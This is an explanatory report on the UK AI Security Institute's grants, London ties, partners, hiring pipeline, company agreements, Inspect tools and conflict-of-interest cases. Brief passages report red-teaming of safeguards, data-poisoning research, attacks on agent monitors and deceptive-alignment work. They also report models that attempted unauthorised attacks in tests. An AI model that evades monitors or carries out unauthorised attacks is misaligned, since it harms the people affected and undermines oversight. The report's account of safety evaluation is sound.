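Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November 2026 that AISI should focus on work where it adds unique value and avoid overstretching its technical staff, whom they called its most critical asset. They gave "becoming a research funder" as an example of what it should not do, although AISI had already been running grant programmes for two years.

The Alignment Project is evidence for the concern about how much staff time grants take. AISI's researchers had to judge most of the 800 outlines, help rewrite 101 proposals and then follow about 60 projects while the institute was testing new models. But the burden depends on how AISI runs a programme. For the systemic safety grants, UKRI organised the reviewing and AISI was involved mainly at the end.

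Little money was available for this research. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's own main funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. Spread over two years, that would be about $18 million a year, 50% more than Open Philanthropy gave in 2024.

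OpenAI also argued that AISI was well placed to direct the money because it had a coalition of funders, a stock of expert-reviewed proposals, and a mandate focused on serious risks. OpenAI is not a neutral judge, since AISI tests its models, but the first two points are documented. AISI's researchers also work on these problems, which should help them recognise good proposals in a field with few established experts.

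Cavanaugh and Camilleri still want AISI to be involved in outside research. They suggest that it develop a research agenda with ARIA on subjects such as AI verification, help set the priorities and lend its technical teams. Their objection is therefore mainly to AISI running the grants itself, since this work would also take up its researchers' time. It would probably be better for AISI to choose the questions and advise on the science while UKRI or ARIA handles applications, payments and reporting. AISI would lose some of its close contact with applicants and some of the recruitment benefit that comes from it.

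## Ties to London's AI companies and safety groups

AISI also gets to know outside researchers it doesn't fund, since many of them work a short journey from its office. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee about the institute's new name from 100 Parliament Street, the address of its ministry, DSIT. AISI's building on Parliament Square fits that address, so AISI probably shared the building with DSIT. By November 2026, the government's web page for AISI listed it as part of the Cabinet Office, a few minutes' walk up Whitehall. This is the clearest evidence of where AISI went after DSIT was abolished, although AISI's own website still named DSIT.

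Working near ministers lets AISI's researchers comment on decisions before officials make them. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalled that in his first few days he was asked to help word the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in South Korea in May 2024. That chance came more from working inside the government than from the office's location. But he also listed meetings between machine-learning researchers, lawyers and policy officials among his favourite parts of the job, and such meetings are easier to arrange when everyone works within a few streets of each other.

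London's other attraction is its AI companies, including Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters there. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues wrote in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and that its policymakers and researchers were within 30 minutes of each other. They were promoting a shared office in London, so they had a reason to praise the city. Oxford and Cambridge are about an hour away by train, which helps explain how AISI could employ professors who kept their university posts.

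### The San Francisco office

AISI announced a San Francisco office in May 2024. It hoped to use the office to recruit staff and to work more closely with its American counterpart and the wider AI research community, according to its *Announcing our San Francisco office*. TechRadar's *UK AI Safety Institute to open new US office* reported that the office would open that summer with a small technical team under a research director.

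There is no public sign that the Bay Area office ever opened. AISI published no later blog post about it, and its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, listed no office there in November 2026. Irving's departure is also weak evidence that it never opened. He left partly because he was moving back to the Bay Area, and a working office there might have let him stay at AISI, though he also wanted to start his own organisation. AISI does not appear to have explained what happened.

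AISI has achieved some of the office's aims from London. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AISI has also persuaded some Americans to move to London. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, studied at Harvard and chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco, according to the New York Times article in The Star.

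### Partners and contractors

The Frontier AI Taskforce needed outside help because it had few researchers and only eight weeks between its first progress report and the Bletchley summit. By the end of October 2023 it had 11 partner organisations, and it described the work of most of them in its first two reports.

| Partner | Work described in the progress reports |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals | assessing risks just beyond the frontier before the summit |
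| Redwood Research and RAND | contributing to the same assessments |
| Trail of Bits | risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI meet |
| Collective Intelligence Project | tests of AI's social effects |
| Center for AI Safety | links with the wider scientific community |
| Apollo Research | risks from loss of human control |
| OpenMined | software for safety research shared between governments and other organisations |
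| Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific | none given |

Apollo Research, a London group, studies how language models behave and what happens inside them. It looks particularly for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce said it had been working with Apollo to understand how people might lose control of AI systems. One of the four sets of demonstrations the taskforce prepared for the summit also covered loss of control, but Hogarth did not say which partner had worked on which set.

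Much less is known about the work of Faculty, a London AI company. Hogarth named it as a partner but did not describe what it did or give the value of any contract.

Only three of the taskforce's 11 partners, Apollo, Faculty and Advai, were London companies or research groups, and at least six were American. The taskforce looked for expertise outside London and sometimes brought it to the city. Two co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, for example, joined on secondment.

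Hogarth reported in February 2024 that AISI had more than 20 partners, and said he wanted it to act as a hub for safety work in companies and universities. AISI later paid Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, to interview researchers about automating their work. In 2025 it ran a large exercise with the American security company Gray Swan in which attackers tried to misuse AI agents. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that they found 62,000 vulnerabilities.

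### Training programmes and shared offices

London matters more as a source of people. The best-documented route into AISI is MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. MATS began in America before AISI existed. *Alan Cooney*, a MATS profile of a former fellow, dates the first full programme to summer 2022, when 31 scholars spent eight weeks in Berkeley. By summer 2026 about 2,200 people were applying for roughly 120 places.

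Some fellows continue their research in an extension programme, partly in London. In spring 2024 the extension had 36 scholars, who worked in London, in Berkeley or remotely, and they visited Google DeepMind's London offices. About five months later, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, according to MATS.

At least three people from MATS went on to work at AISI. Cooney, from the autumn 2022 cohort, led AISI's Autonomous Systems team, which assesses what models can do with little supervision. MATS's *Joseph Bloom* describes Bloom as head of AISI's Model Transparency team. MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team* lists Asa Cooper Stickland, a research scientist who works on AI control, as both a former participant and a mentor, so AISI's staff help to train people it may later want to hire.

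Nobody seems to have published how many people followed this route. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 responses, mostly from people working at AI safety organisations, but gave no separate figure for AISI. Successful alumni were probably more likely to answer. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skills, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

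The London extension had a base at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for safety researchers that opened in September 2023. Fox gave its location as Old Street, a district known for technology start-ups. Apollo and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, rented space there. LISA also hosted ARENA, a four-to-five-week machine-learning bootcamp, and LASR Labs, a research programme. (LASR Labs is separate from the government's Laboratory for AI Security Research, also abbreviated LASR, which ministers named as an AISI partner in 2025.) Fox and colleagues reported that AISI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all hired LISA's residents, but did not say how many.

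People also hear about AISI jobs through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as one of its main causes. The movement's opportunities board listed *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a research post that required at least three days a week in AISI's London office, and tagged it as having a direct high impact on an important cause. An AI system wrote the listing's text, and nothing in it suggests that AISI asked the board to post it. The listing shows that effective altruists regard AISI as a good place to work, but not that AISI recruits mainly among them.

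### Agreements with AI companies

AISI announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind on 11 December 2025, in the form of a memorandum of understanding, which is normally not legally binding. Beaumont said the two would share data and publish together. Their subjects include chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers for signs of trouble, and socio-affective alignment, which concerns whether AI systems are good for the people who become attached to them. They also planned to study AI's effects on the economy.

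Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere instead signed broader memoranda with the British government, each of which includes a commitment to work with AISI. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with AISI on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on helping society withstand the effects of AI.

Some of this cooperation has produced results that neither side could easily have got alone. AISI tried to get biological weapons information past OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards and found dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, and found that such attacks might be easier than researchers had believed. By July 2026 AISI was also attacking the systems that companies use internally to monitor their AI agents.

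In the written answer to Parliament *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) defended AISI's close relationship with the companies, saying that it let them share information that reduced risks. But the agreements did not guarantee access. Kelly reported that Anthropic declined to submit models in September 2026, although it had already promised to work with AISI.

### Inspect

AISI released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, as open source in spring 2024, so anyone can download, use and change it without charge or an agreement with AISI. A tester supplies a set of tasks and chooses a model. Inspect can then give the model tools, run a conversation over several turns, and use a second model to grade the answers. Without shared software, each group has to write its own, and differences between two groups' results may come from their programs instead of the models.

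AISI has since built several tools around Inspect. Inspect Evals, released in November 2024, is a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. In August 2025, AISI released a sandboxing toolkit that keeps AI agents in a closed environment during a test. ControlArena followed that October, for experiments on supervising models that may be working against their users.

Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They want it to become the testing industry's standard, which would lower costs for new companies and give British ones an advantage, because British ones could work with its maintainers. AISI does not appear to have published a count of users. Inspect may be AISI's most durable tie to other organisations, since they could keep using it even if AISI lost access to all unreleased models.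 Wide use would also carry a risk, because a fault in Inspect could distort many groups' results at once.

### How much of London's safety scene did AISI create?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that an "organic ecosystem" had emerged around AISI and the Bletchley summit, and gave the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Apollo and Faculty as examples. They credited this ecosystem with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the economy. Those figures come from a government report on Britain's whole AI assurance industry, which includes companies that check ordinary business software, so they cannot measure what AISI created.

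The dates do not support a strong version of the claim either. DeepMind began in London in 2010 and Faculty in 2014, while GovAI started at Oxford in 2018. MATS was training future AISI staff in 2022. Apollo and LISA are harder to classify because both appeared in 2023, after the government announced the taskforce but before it created AISI. Fox and colleagues listed the government's interest in AI safety among London's advantages, so the taskforce and the coming summit may have encouraged them. They also listed the AI companies' offices and the many researchers who could not or would not move to California, neither of which depended on AISI.

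The clearest example of a new group that grew out of AISI is Resolution, which Irving and several colleagues founded in 2026 and which is based in Berkeley. In London, AISI mostly gave an existing community a large new employer. That was a substantial change, because Fox and colleagues had described a shortage of jobs in the field, with strong graduates of programmes like MATS struggling to find work.

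### A small network

AISI had ties to AI safety groups from the start. In September 2023 the taskforce's researchers included people who had worked at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, both of which it chose as partners. Paul Christiano sat on its advisory board, and another partner, ARC Evals, had grown out of the research centre he co-founded. The taskforce did not say how it handled that connection. Neel Nanda, who mentored AISI team leaders Cooney and Bloom at MATS, works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models AISI tests.

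None of this is improper, but people who learned the subject from the same mentors may share the same blind spots. Irving thought the companies' safety teams worked within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of "a dose of groupthink", and he wanted more independent organisations to try other approaches. AISI can help with that only if its staff think differently from people at the companies many of them came from. Fox and colleagues recognised the same danger at LISA and promised to support a wide range of research, though they relied on an advisory board of tenants' leaders to help choose new members.

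The best defence of these ties is that the field is small everywhere. A government that refused to hire anyone with links to AI companies or safety groups would have had very few people able to test a frontier model. AISI also draws on people from outside this network. Summerfield is a neuroscientist, and other staff came from the intelligence agencies. In a statement published by UK Parliament in February 2025, ministers said AISI would work with bodies including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

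AISI's dependence on the companies is more worrying than its shared background with them. They can withhold their models, and some help fund its Alignment Project, so AISI has a reason to avoid offending them. Its public record suggests that it offends them when necessary. On 28 September 2026, while the White House was still asking OpenAI to hold back new models, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during one of AISI's tests.

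The AI Security Institute has said that it never endorses a model as safe and that it cannot publish all its results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has softened or held back anything beyond the criticism it publishes.

### Conflict-of-interest rules in practice

The taskforce's staff were subject to DSIT's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy. When they left, they also had to follow the government's business appointment rules, which can delay or restrict a former official's next job. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic to remove a conflict of interest, a decision he called expensive. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 it might soon be worth $900 billion.

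The advisory board offered a different kind of protection because it included people with no career in AI. Three of its first seven members were senior national security officials, and a fourth was Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. But the taskforce set up the board to provide expertise and did not mention any power to examine conflicts of interest.

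Its vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was later involved in the best public test of the rules, though the case concerned ARIA, the research funding agency he had chaired since its foundation, rather than AISI. At the start of September 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic, which already had a commercial licence with ARIA, to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain ARIA's chair. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which had absorbed much of DSIT, had reviewed and approved this arrangement on condition that he step back from any business where a conflict could arise.

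Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. In the committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked Narayan what assessment the government had made and whether it would ever consider a conflict too serious to resolve this way. Three days later Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) noted that the approved safeguards had lasted five days and that nobody had accused Clifford of wrongdoing. He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

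The department's review had followed the rules, but Parliament would not accept its conclusion. That should concern AISI, which deals with the same companies and has also relied on a ministry's conflict-of-interest policy. AISI does not appear to have published how many of its staff have declared a conflict, or how often the government has placed restrictions on a departing employee's next job.

Public pressure from MPs settled Clifford's case, but MPs have had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. The Business and Trade Committee complained in a letter to De Zoete around September 2026 that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then proposed a date when Parliament was in recess and the committee's members were unavailable. The delay may be partly due to that summer's changes of ministry and director.
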